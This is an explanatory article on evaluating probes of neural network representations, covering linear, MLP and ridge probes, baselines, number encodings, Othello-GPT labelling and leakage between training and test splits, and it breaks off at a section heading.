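# How to evaluate classification and regression probes of neural network representations

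## What a probe is and what its score can show

A neural network processes an input, such as a sentence or a picture, through a series of layers, each of which computes numbers called activations. The list of activations for one input at a given layer and position is a representation of that input. No designer decides what these numbers stand for. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input, called the target, from the representation alone. The target might be a word's part of speech or a named city's latitude. If the probe predicts well on inputs that weren't used to train it, evaluators take this as evidence that the representation carries information about the target, but they disagree about what more they can conclude.

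Neuroscientists used this method before machine-learning researchers did. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, in *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021), trace it to studies from 2003 onwards in which classifiers predicted features of a stimulus from the brain activity it evoked. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2022), the standard critical survey, dates perhaps the earliest studies of artificial networks to 2015. Those studies probed word embeddings (fixed vectors, one per word). In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio fitted a linear classifier to each layer of several image-recognition networks. They called these classifiers "probes" and compared them to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell almost steadily with depth, from 99%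 on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers.

A language model can be asked a question directly, but its answer may be less accurate than a probe's. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) compared the two approaches on five models that reviewed code for security flaws. When prompted for a yes or no, the models were right 49 to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Probes on the same models' activations were right 72 to 77% of the time.

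### How to build one

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) asked whether the Llama-2 family of language models carries information about where places are. They assembled 39,585 place names with the latitude and longitude of each.

The network is frozen, so its weights do not change while the probe learns. Alain and Bengio enforce this by blocking the gradient that would otherwise flow back from the probe and adjust the network. Without the block, training could add information about the target to the activations that the evaluator wants to measure.

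Next, the evaluator runs every input through the network and saves the activations. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and has a separate vector for each token at each layer, so the evaluator must choose a position. Gurnee and Tegmark used the vector at the last token of each name. For *n* names and vectors of length *d*, this gives a table of *n* rows and *d* columns per layer, where *d* is 4,096 in the smallest Llama-2 model. The choice of position can matter a good deal. On a companion dataset of news headlines, the probes did notably better on a full stop added after the headline than on the headline's own last token. Other evaluators average the vectors over all the tokens of a text.

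The evaluator then labels each row with its known target value, trains the probe on some of the rows, and scores it on the others. The evaluator must also choose a layer. According to *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026), researchers either pick a middle layer, because they think information is richest there, or train a probe at every layer and keep the best. If they compare layers, they must not use the test rows to choose one. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026), for example, reduced each of 270 texts to one averaged vector of 2,560 numbers, used 216 of the texts to select the layer and train the probe, and used the remaining 54 once, to test the probe at the selected layer.

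In Belinkov's notation, a probe's score depends on the probe, the dataset used to train and test the probe, the network, and the dataset used to train the network. People often quote the score as if it depended only on the network.

### Three probes in equations

Write *h* for a representation, a vector of *d* numbers. When the target is one of *K* labels, the simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

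Here *W* is a *K* × *d* matrix of learned weights, and *b* is a vector of *K* learned offsets. *Wh* + *b* gives one raw score per label. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the *K* values in $\hat{p}$ are positive and add up to one. The probe predicts the label with the largest value. Training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log \hat{p}_y$ over the training examples, where *y* is the correct label. Alain and Bengio note that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

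The MLP probe (for "multilayer perceptron") puts a hidden layer in between:

$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$$

The number of hidden units is *m*. $W_1$ has *m* rows and *d* columns, $W_2$ has *K* rows and *m* columns, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are offsets of length *m* and *K*. The function *g* is usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without *g*, the two matrices would multiply into one, and the probe would be linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, use this form (omitting the offsets for brevity) with 1,000 hidden units by default. For 45 part-of-speech labels and vectors of length 4,096, a linear probe has 184,365 parameters to learn, and an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units has 4,142,045, more than twenty times as many.

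When the target is a number, the usual choice is ridge regression, which has a solution in closed form:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

*A* is the table of activations, with one row per training example. *Y* holds the true target values, in two columns if the target is latitude and longitude. *W* holds the weights, *I* is the identity matrix of size *d*, and λ is a positive number that the evaluator sets. The first term is the squared error on the training examples. The second penalises large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit noise in its training set. Gurnee and Tegmark choose λ by cross-validation within the training data. For a new representation, the prediction is $h^\top \hat{W}$. The formula has no intercept, so an evaluator either subtracts the means from *A* and *Y* beforehand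 or fits an intercept separately.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives one formula for linear classification and regression probes, a weighted sum plus an offset. A classification probe passes the result through a softmax, and a regression probe uses it directly. Removing the softmax from an MLP probe likewise turns it into a regression probe. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted an MLP regression probe with 256 hidden units alongside their ridge probe. On world places in the smallest Llama-2 model, the MLP reached an R² of 0.897, compared with 0.881 for ridge. (R² is one minus the mean squared prediction error divided by the target's variance, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.) Because the hidden layer improved R² so little, they concluded that location is at least linearly decodable.

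### Accuracy and the majority baseline

The accuracy of a classification probe is the share of held-out examples that it labels correctly. Suppose a probe predicts the tense of a sentence and gets 160 of 200 test sentences right, so its accuracy is 0.80. If 150 of those sentences are in the present tense, a classifier that ignores the representation and always answers "present" scores 0.75. This is the majority baseline, and the probe beats it by ten sentences. If the test set were half present and half past, the baseline would be 0.50, and an accuracy of 0.80 would be a far better result.

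With more labels the baseline drops, so a modest accuracy can be far above it. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) classified short stories by which of twelve emotions a character feels. Guessing uniformly would be right 8.3% of the time, and always choosing the most common emotion would be right 11.2% of the time. The classifiers were right 41 to 51% of the time. Their input was the average of fixed word vectors over each story, which ignores word order, and included no language model activations. So a classifier can be about four times as accurate as the majority baseline even when no network has processed the story.

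### Decodable, more than the surface, or used

People cite probe scores in support of three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The most modest claim is that the target is **decodable**, meaning that a stated kind of probe can predict it from the representation at a stated layer and position. A held-out score is the right evidence for this claim, but it must beat the majority baseline (or, for regression, an R² of zero) by more than chance would explain on a test set of that size. The code-security probes and the probes for latitude and longitude meet this standard.

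A stronger claim is that the representation holds **information beyond what is on the surface of the input**. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes how a high score can mislead about this. A probe for grammatical category may score well only because the representation records which word is present, since most words belong to one category most of the time. To check, the evaluator trains the same kind of probe on something simpler than the representation and compares the scores. Barenholtz did this for the Llama-2 result, using the same places and the same split into training and test data. Averaged word vectors for the place names gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the original Llama-2 probes. Much of the decodable geography was therefore available from fixed word associations, and only the remainder can count as evidence for the stronger claim. Garg (2026), in *How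 High Is 0.6?*, calls the score from the simpler input a floor and pairs it with a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. A control task, which has random labels, guards against a separate problem, that the probe has memorised its answers.

The strongest claim is that the network **uses** the target when it computes its output. No score on held-out data tests this directly. Belinkov explains that the network and the probe are trained separately, so the network's own task plays no part in training or scoring the probe once the activations are saved. As Barez and colleagues point out, a representation can also hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer reads. A probe will find this information just as readily. To show use, the evaluator has to intervene by removing or altering the information in the activations and checking whether the output changes.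 Gurnee and Tegmark caution that their own probe results do not show use by themselves.

### Why accuracy alone goes no further than decodability

Even if a probe recovers a property 99% of the time, its accuracy does not prove that the network computed the property. Hewitt and Liang explain that when the representation is a lossless encoding of the input, a flexible enough probe can learn "*any* task" from it, given "enough training data".

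An encoding is lossless if no two inputs share a representation, and in that case some function maps each representation back to its input. Any label that depends only on the input is therefore also a function of the representation, because the label can be computed from the recovered input. A large enough MLP probe can approximate this combined function, and enough labelled examples will let it learn to. The probe can then compute the label itself even if the network never did, and it could have done the same from the raw input.

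In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the premise for the usual kind of transformer language model. With probability one, different prompts lead to different vectors at the last token, even though transformers contain many steps that look as if they discard information. The proof assumes smooth components and random initial weights, conditions that GPT-2 meets, according to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no pair with the same representation. Their theorem applies both before and after training, so losslessness is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

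Neuroscientists call the resulting mistake "decoding from the retina". The signal from the eye determines which objects are in view, so a strong enough decoder could name them from the retina alone, but nobody thinks the retina recognises objects. Alain and Bengio made a similar point by printing a picture of a lion beside the hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump contains more information than the picture but does not help a person who needs to notice the lion. Later layers cannot add information about the input, but they can rearrange it so that a simple readout can extract it, which is the reason for keeping probes simple.

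Even a linear probe can score well when the network has not learned the target. When Alain and Bengio put linear probes on an untrained network for handwritten digits, the random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. A linear probe can also construct its target from other features, a concern Gurnee and Tegmark raise about their own map. Suppose Llama-2 has one direction in its activations for "is in Peru", another for "is in Norway", and so on, but none for latitude. A linear probe can weight each country's direction by that country's latitude, which would place every town at the centre of its country. The geometry would then come from the training labels. Barenholtz calculated that a predictor given only each place's country reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude, higher than the Llama-2 probes.

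The strength of the "any task" argument in a given study depends on whether the probe has enough training data. The argument is strong for part of speech, because a few thousand sentences cover most of the common words, and a probe that can identify a word can memorise its part of speech. It is weaker for latitude, because spelling gives only weak hints about where an unfamiliar town lies. A probe that predicts latitude well for towns outside its training data is therefore using something the network learned in training, but the score does not show whether that is a map, a list of countries or a set of word associations.

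Low scores also need careful interpretation. *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence that a property is absent, since the failure shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present, whether a linear probe can extract it, and how complex a decoder it requires. If a language model meets the conditions of the losslessness theorem, the last token's vector determines everything the prompt determines. A probe that fails to decode a property the prompt determines from that vector was therefore too simple or had too few training examples.

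## Choosing between a classification probe and a regression probe

The choice of probe is obvious for a part of speech, which is a label, and for a latitude, which is a number. Many other targets suit either type of probe. An evaluator can treat the first digit of a sum as a quantity from 0 to 9 or as one of ten classes, and years, ages and star ratings allow the same choice. The choice matters because, on the same activations, one type may be right nine times in ten while the other is hardly ever right.

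### What the two losses reward

A regression probe usually minimises squared error, which grows with the distance between the prediction and the true value. If the true digit is 3, predicting 4 gives a squared error of 1 and predicting 9 gives 36. A classification probe minimises cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability the probe gives the correct label, so the loss is the same whether the rest of the probability goes to 4 or to 9.

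Regression makes sense only when the labels have an order and the distances between them are meaningful. A set of twelve emotions has no such order or distances, so if an evaluator numbers them 1 to 12 and fits a regression, the score will depend on the numbering. Star ratings have an order, but the step from one star to two may not equal the step from four to five, and squared error treats the two steps as equal.

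The losses also favor different predictions when the activations don't determine the answer. If the activations are equally consistent with the digits 2 and 8, the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is their average, 5, even though the activations rule out 5. A classification probe can instead assign half its probability to 2 and half to 8. Predicting the average may still be a sensible compromise when the target is a quantity such as latitude.

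The two probes also require different geometry. A linear regression probe has one weight vector, so it succeeds only if the values lie in order, at roughly even spacing, along one direction in the activations. A linear classification probe has a weight vector for every label, so the labels can lie in any arrangement where each one has the highest score in its own region.

### Few examples per value, or none

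A linear classification probe needs more data than a linear regression probe because it has a separate weight vector for each label. With 1,000 labels and activations of length 4,096, it has about 4.1 million weights, and it learns what is distinctive about each label from examples with that label. The regression probe has 4,096 weights and an intercept, and every example helps to set all of them, so examples labeled 41 and 43 help it predict 42.

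If 42 never appears in training, an ordinary classification probe cannot learn when to choose it. A regression probe can still predict 42 correctly, but only if the pattern it learned from other values also holds there. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained probes to recover integers from their word embeddings, using 80% of the integers from −500 to 500. The probes did well on the held-out integers inside that range. They failed when the test range was extended to −2,000 and 2,000, and with embeddings from BERT, an early language model, their predictions usually stayed near the highest training value. An evaluator who tests unseen values should say whether they lie between the training values or beyond them.

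A regression probe can also have too little data. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) fitted linear regressions to sentence embeddings to recover a number in each sentence. They reported adjusted R² values from 1.01 to 4.98, all above 1, the maximum for an ordinary R². The adjustment multiplies the unexplained share of the variance, 1 − R², by (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *p* − 1), where *n* is the number of examples and *p* the number of features. With 300 test examples and 384 features, this multiplier is negative, so a worse fit gives a higher score. By this formula, the 4.98 corresponds to an ordinary R² of about −0.13, and the 1.01 reported for several models with 4,096 features corresponds to about 0.87. Deng and colleagues took the higher scores to mean that the numbers were easier to decode.

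### Binning and taking logarithms

An evaluator with a continuous target can train a classification probe by dividing the range into bins. Suppose the target is spread evenly from 0 to 999 and divided into ten bins of 100. Then 200 and 299 get the same label, while 199 gets a different one. Even a probe that predicts every bin correctly will be off by about 25 on average if its prediction is taken as the middle of the bin. Cross-entropy also ignores the order of the bins, so it penalizes a miss by one bin as much as a miss by nine.

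Binning loses little if the evaluator only wants to know whether the representation encodes rough size, because the ten bin midpoints account for 99% of the target's variance. But a probe trained on the bins can't show whether the representation distinguishes 240 from 241, since both values fall in the same bin. Narrower bins recover some detail but leave fewer examples in each. If the target is right-skewed, bins of equal width put most of the examples into the lowest bin, so bins with equal numbers of examples work better.

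Binning a continuous variable sometimes reveals a feature that a linear regression misses. If middle-aged people share a direction in the activations that both the young and the old lack, a linear classification probe with three age bins will pick it up, but a linear regression on age will not, because the activation along that direction rises and then falls with age.

Skewed targets also cause problems for regression. Numbers in text, populations and prices span many orders of magnitude, so the largest values dominate the squared error, and a probe trained to minimize it can neglect the small ones. For example, a 1% error on a target of five billion is 50 million, which adds 25 times as much to the squared error as predicting zero for a target of ten million.

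The usual remedy is to predict the logarithm. In base 2, an error of 1 means that the prediction is off by a factor of two, whether the true value is 50 or five billion. Zero has no logarithm, so a common choice is to use log(*x* + 1). A linear probe that predicts log *x* well shows that relative size is linearly decodable, but not that *x* itself is.

### Zhu and colleagues: high correlation, few exact hits

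Language models sometimes get simple sums wrong, possibly because their representations of numbers are imprecise. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested this on two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. They wrote 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each number length from 2 to 10 digits, and saved the hidden states (internal representations) at every layer. To predict the first number in each question, they fitted ridge regression with λ = 0.1 to the hidden states at that number's last digit. They used log₂ of the number as the target because, they said, regression on the raw values could go wrong over such a wide range.

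Pearson *r* and R² were high at every layer. Zhu and colleagues also converted each prediction back to an ordinary number and counted how often it fell within 1% of the true value. The share was under 50% at every layer of every model.

A tolerance of 1% is strict on this scale, since it allows an error of only about 0.014 in log₂ on a target that runs from about 3 to 33. A high R², by contrast, is easy to reach. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a predictor that uses only the number of digits reaches an R² of 0.99. The probes at the first layer of Llama-2-7B seem to have done something close to this, since their predictions for numbers of the same length formed horizontal bands. Their high R² is therefore weak evidence that the network had computed a value by that layer. By layer 10 the predictions followed the true values closely, and in late layers they became noisier again.

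Zhu and colleagues suggested two explanations for the missing precision: the models encode numbers nonlinearly, or they encode them imprecisely. To test the first, they tried an MLP probe with 256 hidden units and found no clear advantage over the linear probe. Both probes had the same target and squared-error loss, so the test did not show whether a different target would do better.

This paper's title mentions only "the value of numbers", but Zhu and colleagues used log₂ in all their experiments. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) nevertheless cites it as evidence that linear targets fit better than logarithmic ones. The newer paper's own results are consistent with those of Zhu and colleagues. Differences in log-magnitude explained 55 to 63% of the variance in the distances between number representations, compared with 8 to 15% for differences in the number of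 digits.

### Levy and Geva: one digit at a time

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B added several numbers and got the sum wrong, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. When the correct sum was 833, for example, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. If the model represented the sum as a single noisy quantity, errors close to the correct sum should have been the most common.

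They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. The probe maps the representation *h* to two numbers, and its target is a point on a circle:

$$P = \arg\min_{P'} \sum \left\| P'h - \left[\cos\tfrac{2\pi t}{b},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi t}{b}\right] \right\|_2^2$$

Here *t* is the digit, *b* is the base (10 for ordinary digits), and the sum runs over the training examples. To read off a digit, the evaluator converts the angle of the predicted point back to a position between 0 and *b*. The probe is trained by regression, using squared error on two coordinates, but it is scored as a classifier because the answer is one of ten digits and is either right or wrong. The circle also puts 9 next to 0, unlike a straight scale from 0 to 9.

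Levy and Geva ran the numbers up to 2,000 through Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, trained probes on 1,800 of them and tested on the other 200. They counted a number as correct only if the probes got every digit right. Averaged over all but the earliest layers, accuracy in base 10 was 0.91 for Llama and 0.92 for Mistral. In most other bases it was no higher than 0.2. When they put the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions, accuracy fell below 0.01.

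Part of that gap arises because predicting digits leaves more room for error. Ten digits on a circle are 36 degrees apart, so a prediction can be off by nearly 18 degrees and still be nearest to the right digit. With 2,000 positions, the limit is 0.09 degrees. Splitting the number into digits also solves the shortage of examples. Each of the 2,000 numbers occurs only once, but each final digit occurs about 180 times in training, so even a number that is only in the test set is made of digits that are common in the training set. Room for error cannot explain why base 10 did so much better than bases 9 and 11, because those bases allow errors of a similar size. The comparison between bases is therefore better evidence than the gap that decimal digits are present in the representation.

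### Why a straight line fails on a circle

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) compared four probes on the same activations. They gave 800 additions of three-digit numbers to Gemma 2 2B and took its hidden state at the equals sign. Each probe had to predict the first digit of the answer the model was about to give. They trained the probes on 70% of the additions and tested them on the rest.

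The linear regression probe, with its output rounded to the nearest whole number, did poorly at every layer. A circular probe, a linear classification probe and an MLP classification probe all improved with depth and levelled off at around 92% in the last few layers. Results were similar, at over 90%, when the target was the first digit of the correct answer.

Two of these four probes are linear: the regression probe that failed and the ten-way classification probe that succeeded. A small calculation shows how that can happen. Place the digits 0 to 9 evenly around a circle, as Levy and Geva's target does, and suppose that the activations consist of just the two coordinates. The least-squares prediction for digit *k* is

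$$\hat{k} = 4.5 - \cos(36^\circ k) - 3.08\,\sin(36^\circ k)$$

Suppose a network represents the digits 0 to 9 as evenly spaced points on a circle. A linear regression probe fitted by least squares predicts 1.88 for both 1 and 3, and 3.5 for both 0 and 4. After rounding, at most one of the ten predictions is correct. The fit is still respectable by the usual regression measures, with a Pearson *r* of 0.80 and an R² of 0.63. A linear classification probe can give each digit a weight vector that points at that digit's position on the circle. Each digit's own vector then produces the highest score, so the probe classifies all ten correctly.

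The same reasoning applies to hours, months and compass bearings. For such a target, it is safer to fit the probe to the cosine and sine of the angle than to the angle itself. Sun and colleagues' circular probe worked well with a loss on the angle, but that loss counted a prediction of 9.8 for a true value of 0 as a large error, even though the two values are close together on the circle.

### Kadlčík and colleagues: naming a number that was not in training

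*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) probed input embeddings for the exact values of numbers. It used models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, which have a single token for every integer from 0 to 999. An input embedding is the fixed vector that a model looks up for a token before its first layer. Each model has only one such vector for 42, so if 42 is in the test set, the training set has no example of it.

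They compared four probes. Writing *h* for the embedding:

$$f_{\mathrm{lin}}(h) = a^\top h + b$$

$$f_{\mathrm{loglin}}(h) = \exp(a^\top h + b) - 1$$

$$f_{\mathrm{bin}}(h) = (W_{\mathrm{out}}B)^\top (W_{\mathrm{in}}h)$$

$$f_{\mathrm{sin}}(h) = (W_{\mathrm{out}}S)^\top (W_{\mathrm{in}}h)$$

The linear and log-linear probes are regressions, and Kadlčík and colleagues rounded the probes' outputs to the nearest integer. The binary and sinusoidal probes are classifiers that score every integer and choose the integer with the highest score. They use fixed tables, *B* and *S*, that contain a code for each integer. The code in *B* is the integer written in binary, and the code in *S* is a list of sines and cosines of the integer at various frequencies. Training adjusts only the matrices $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, which map the embedding and the code into a shared 100-dimensional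 space.

The fixed codes are what allow a classifier to name a number that it never met. If $s_n$ is the code of the integer *n*, the sinusoidal probe's score for *n* is

$$(W_{\mathrm{out}}s_n)^\top (W_{\mathrm{in}}h)$$

An ordinary linear classification probe has a separate weight vector for 42, which it can learn properly only from examples of 42. Here the probe calculates that vector by multiplying $s_{42}$ by $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, which it has learned from the other integers. Suppose the embeddings contain one wave that repeats every ten numbers and another that rises slowly over hundreds. The probe can then learn the fast wave's value at 42 from 32 and 52, and the slow wave's approximate value from 41 and 43. Together, these values distinguish 42 from the other integers, even though 42 was absent from training.

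Kadlčík and colleagues used 20-fold cross-validation, holding out 50 of the 1,000 integers in each round. The candidate classes were the 950 training integers during training and all 1,000 during testing, so chance accuracy was 0.1%. The sinusoidal probe was close to perfect on most models and consistently outperformed the other three probes. For the smallest Llama 3 model, it misclassified only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The binary probe can also predict unseen numbers but did worse, so a fixed code must also match how the embeddings vary.

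The probes' accuracy might therefore come mostly from the sines rather than the embeddings. Kadlčík and colleagues tested this by giving the probes random vectors, and then the real embeddings in shuffled order. Accuracy was zero in both tests.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. The sinusoidal probe scored low on it, and its embeddings showed little of the wave pattern visible in the other models. Yet it got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, compared with 22% and 28% for OLMo 2 1B, the smallest model in the family. It must therefore distinguish numbers in some way that this probe does not fit.

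### Do these results contradict each other?

The studies by Zhu and colleagues and by Kadlčík and colleagues measured different things, although the second presents its finding as contradicting the claim that models encode numbers linearly. Zhu and colleagues probed hidden states, in the middle of a question, for numbers of up to ten digits that the models read over several tokens. Kadlčík and colleagues probed input embeddings, outside any context, for numbers that fit in one token. A network could have precise embeddings but lose precision in later layers, or it could represent 417 precisely but never do so for 4,170,285,336.

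*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping team, partly fills this gap. The team probed the hidden states at every layer of six models, using numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking, and tested on numbers that were not in the training set. They used the earlier sinusoidal probe and a new version that learns the frequency, height and offset of each wave. Both exceeded 80% in all but two cases and 90% in most, and did better than the other kinds of probe. The difference between embeddings and hidden states is therefore not the main reason for the low precision that Zhu and colleagues found, at least for numbers under 1,000.

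Probes do less well on longer numbers. Štefánik and colleagues tried to recover every token of a multi-token number from the representation of its last token in the smallest Llama 3 model. They recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the token five places back. They also did not include any model above 30 billion parameters, so their study does not explain OLMo 2 32B.

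The new probe also worked with very little data. For the days of the week, it was trained on six days and tested on the seventh, with each day held out in turn. It predicted six of the seven days correctly on every model, and eleven of the twelve months. The error was always on the first item in the list. Reversing the list moved the error to the new first item, so it came from how the probe handles position zero, not from how the models represent Monday.

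A regression on log *x* can decode a number's magnitude, and a classifier with periodic codes can decode its exact identity, from the same vector. Some targets depend on identity alone. For example, 7 and 997 are far apart on the number line but have the same remainder after division by 10. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) used classification probes for such remainders and scored them with Cohen's κ, which is accuracy corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect on models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Visible waves alone don't show that the remainder classes are separable. In the same paper, an LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger wave with a period of ten than a transformer did, but its ten remainder classes were far less separable.

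To find out whether a model represents which of two values is larger, it can help to train a classification probe on the comparison instead of comparing a regression probe's predictions. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested models on which of two numbers is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. A linear regression probe trained to predict log₂ of each number reached an R² above 0.998 for Mistral-7B. But for pairs that differed by less than about 15%, comparing the two predicted values was no better than chance. A linear classification probe trained to predict which number was larger generally did better, and much better for four of the seven models.

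The classifier also had the advantage of using the representation at the end of the question, while the regressions used the representations of the numbers themselves. Yuchi and colleagues also ran a regression from the end of the question, with the logarithm of the ratio as its target. For three models, this regression did about as well as the classifier, so position and target seem to account for the improvement, and the switch to classification added little. For the other four, classification itself helped.

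### The labels can matter more than the probe

Even the right type of probe needs labels that match what the network represents. A well-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained on transcripts of the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The network learned to predict legal next moves from lists of moves, such as "E3", without being given the rules or shown a board.

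Li and colleagues asked whether the network's activations contained the state of the board. For each square, they trained a classification probe to label it black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while MLP probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. They concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation does not have "a simple linear form".

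*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) uses the same trained network but changes the labels, marking each square as mine, theirs or empty from the point of view of the player about to move. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) uses these labels too, on a network trained for that study. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

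| Study | Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% |
| Li and colleagues | MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | MLP | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.8% |
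| Hazineh and colleagues | Linear | Mine, theirs, empty | 99.5% |

To see why the labels make such a difference, take one occupied square. Let *m* be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs. Let *t* be +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc's colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product of the two:

$$c = m \times t$$

A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or theirs on White's turn. Suppose the activations contain *m* along one direction and *t* along another, where *m* is 1 for mine and −1 for theirs, and *t* is 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The product *mt* is then 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, but a linear probe can only add multiples of *m* and *t*, and no such sum equals their product. If the four combinations are equally common, colour has zero correlation with both *m* and *t*, so the best least-squares linear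 prediction is no better than a guess. An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, ReLU(*m* + *t*) and ReLU(−*m* − *t*), whose sum is 2 for every black disc and 0 for every white one.

When the labels are "mine" and "theirs", the target is *m* itself, which a linear probe can read directly. Relabelling loses no information about the board, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one set of labels into the other. An evaluator could get the same result with the original labels by training one linear probe on Black's turns and another on White's.

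The calculation also accounts for the scores of about 75%. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, and a linear probe can detect it. Nanda and colleagues separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. Since roughly half the squares are empty on average over a game, a probe that identifies all of them and guesses the colour of every disc will classify about 75% of squares correctly.

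Hazineh and colleagues explain why the network would represent discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white, as a person watching the game would describe them. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and whether a move is legal depends only on which discs belong to the player making it and which belong to the opponent.

When a linear probe fails and an MLP probe succeeds, an evaluator should check whether the target is a simple combination of two things, such as ownership and turn, before concluding that the representation is nonlinear. This can mean trying many sets of labels, and each one is another chance to get a high score by luck. Nanda and colleagues' relabelling is convincing because it follows from the rules of the game and raises accuracy from 75% to over 99%. As with layers, the evaluator should choose among encodings without looking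 at the test set.

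## Splitting the data and measuring uncertainty

A held-out score measures generalization only if the test items differ from the training items in the way the claim requires. Holding out rows at random often isn't enough, because probing datasets tend to contain groups of related rows, such as positions from one game, sentences from one document, or questions about one person.

### Keep related items on the same side

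If an evaluator of the Othello probes assigns positions to training and test at random, nearly every test position has similar positions from its own game in the training set, because a game has about 60 moves and each changes only a few squares. A flexible probe can then score well by recognizing the game and recalling its board. Assigning whole games to either training or test prevents this, but some overlap remains because there are only four legal first moves and early positions recur across games. The evaluator should also drop test positions whose exact move sequence occurs in training.

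*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) measured the effect of such a leak on probes that detect hallucinated answers to questions about scientists. An MLP probe had a much higher AUROC when questions about the same scientist could fall on both sides of the split. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The leak raised the AUROC of a different detection method by only 0.01 to 0.03, so its effect depends on the method as well as the data.

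Leaks between training and test data can expose nearly all the test answers. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used a probe to predict which of two replies people preferred. Each pair of replies supplied two rows of data: the difference between two activation vectors, and the same difference with its sign reversed. Any probe of this design that gets one row right also gets the other right, so splitting by row leaked the answers to test rows whose reversed copies were in the training set.

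A leak can also push a score below chance. A second probe in that paper judged replies one at a time. For 74% of the test replies, the training set contained the paired reply from the same conversation, which had the opposite label. The probe therefore tended to give the test reply the wrong label, and its accuracy was 21.75%. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) had the same problem with near-identical pairs of examples and warns that scores from such a split are useless for choosing a layer.

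| Study | Measure | Related items on both sides | Related items kept together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Llama | AUROC | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Mistral | AUROC | 0.867 | 0.681 |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Qwen | AUROC | 0.863 | 0.713 |
| *Reading Human Preference*, pair probe | Accuracy | 84.5% | 61.5% |
| *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, layer 8 | Accuracy | 24.4% | 56% |

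The comparisons are imperfect because the grouped AUROCs pool five folds while the others come from single holdouts. The 61.5% also reflects a fix to the way long texts were cut.

Grouping doesn't always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) probed for errors in worked solutions, many of them variants of the same problem, and grouped and ungrouped splits gave AUROCs within 0.003 of each other on all five models. But running the grouped split is the only way to know whether grouping matters, and it takes almost no extra work. It is also easy to verify that no group appears on both sides of the split. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) makes this check in code, after leakage had inflated earlier results on the same model.

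### Choose the layer and penalty inside the training data

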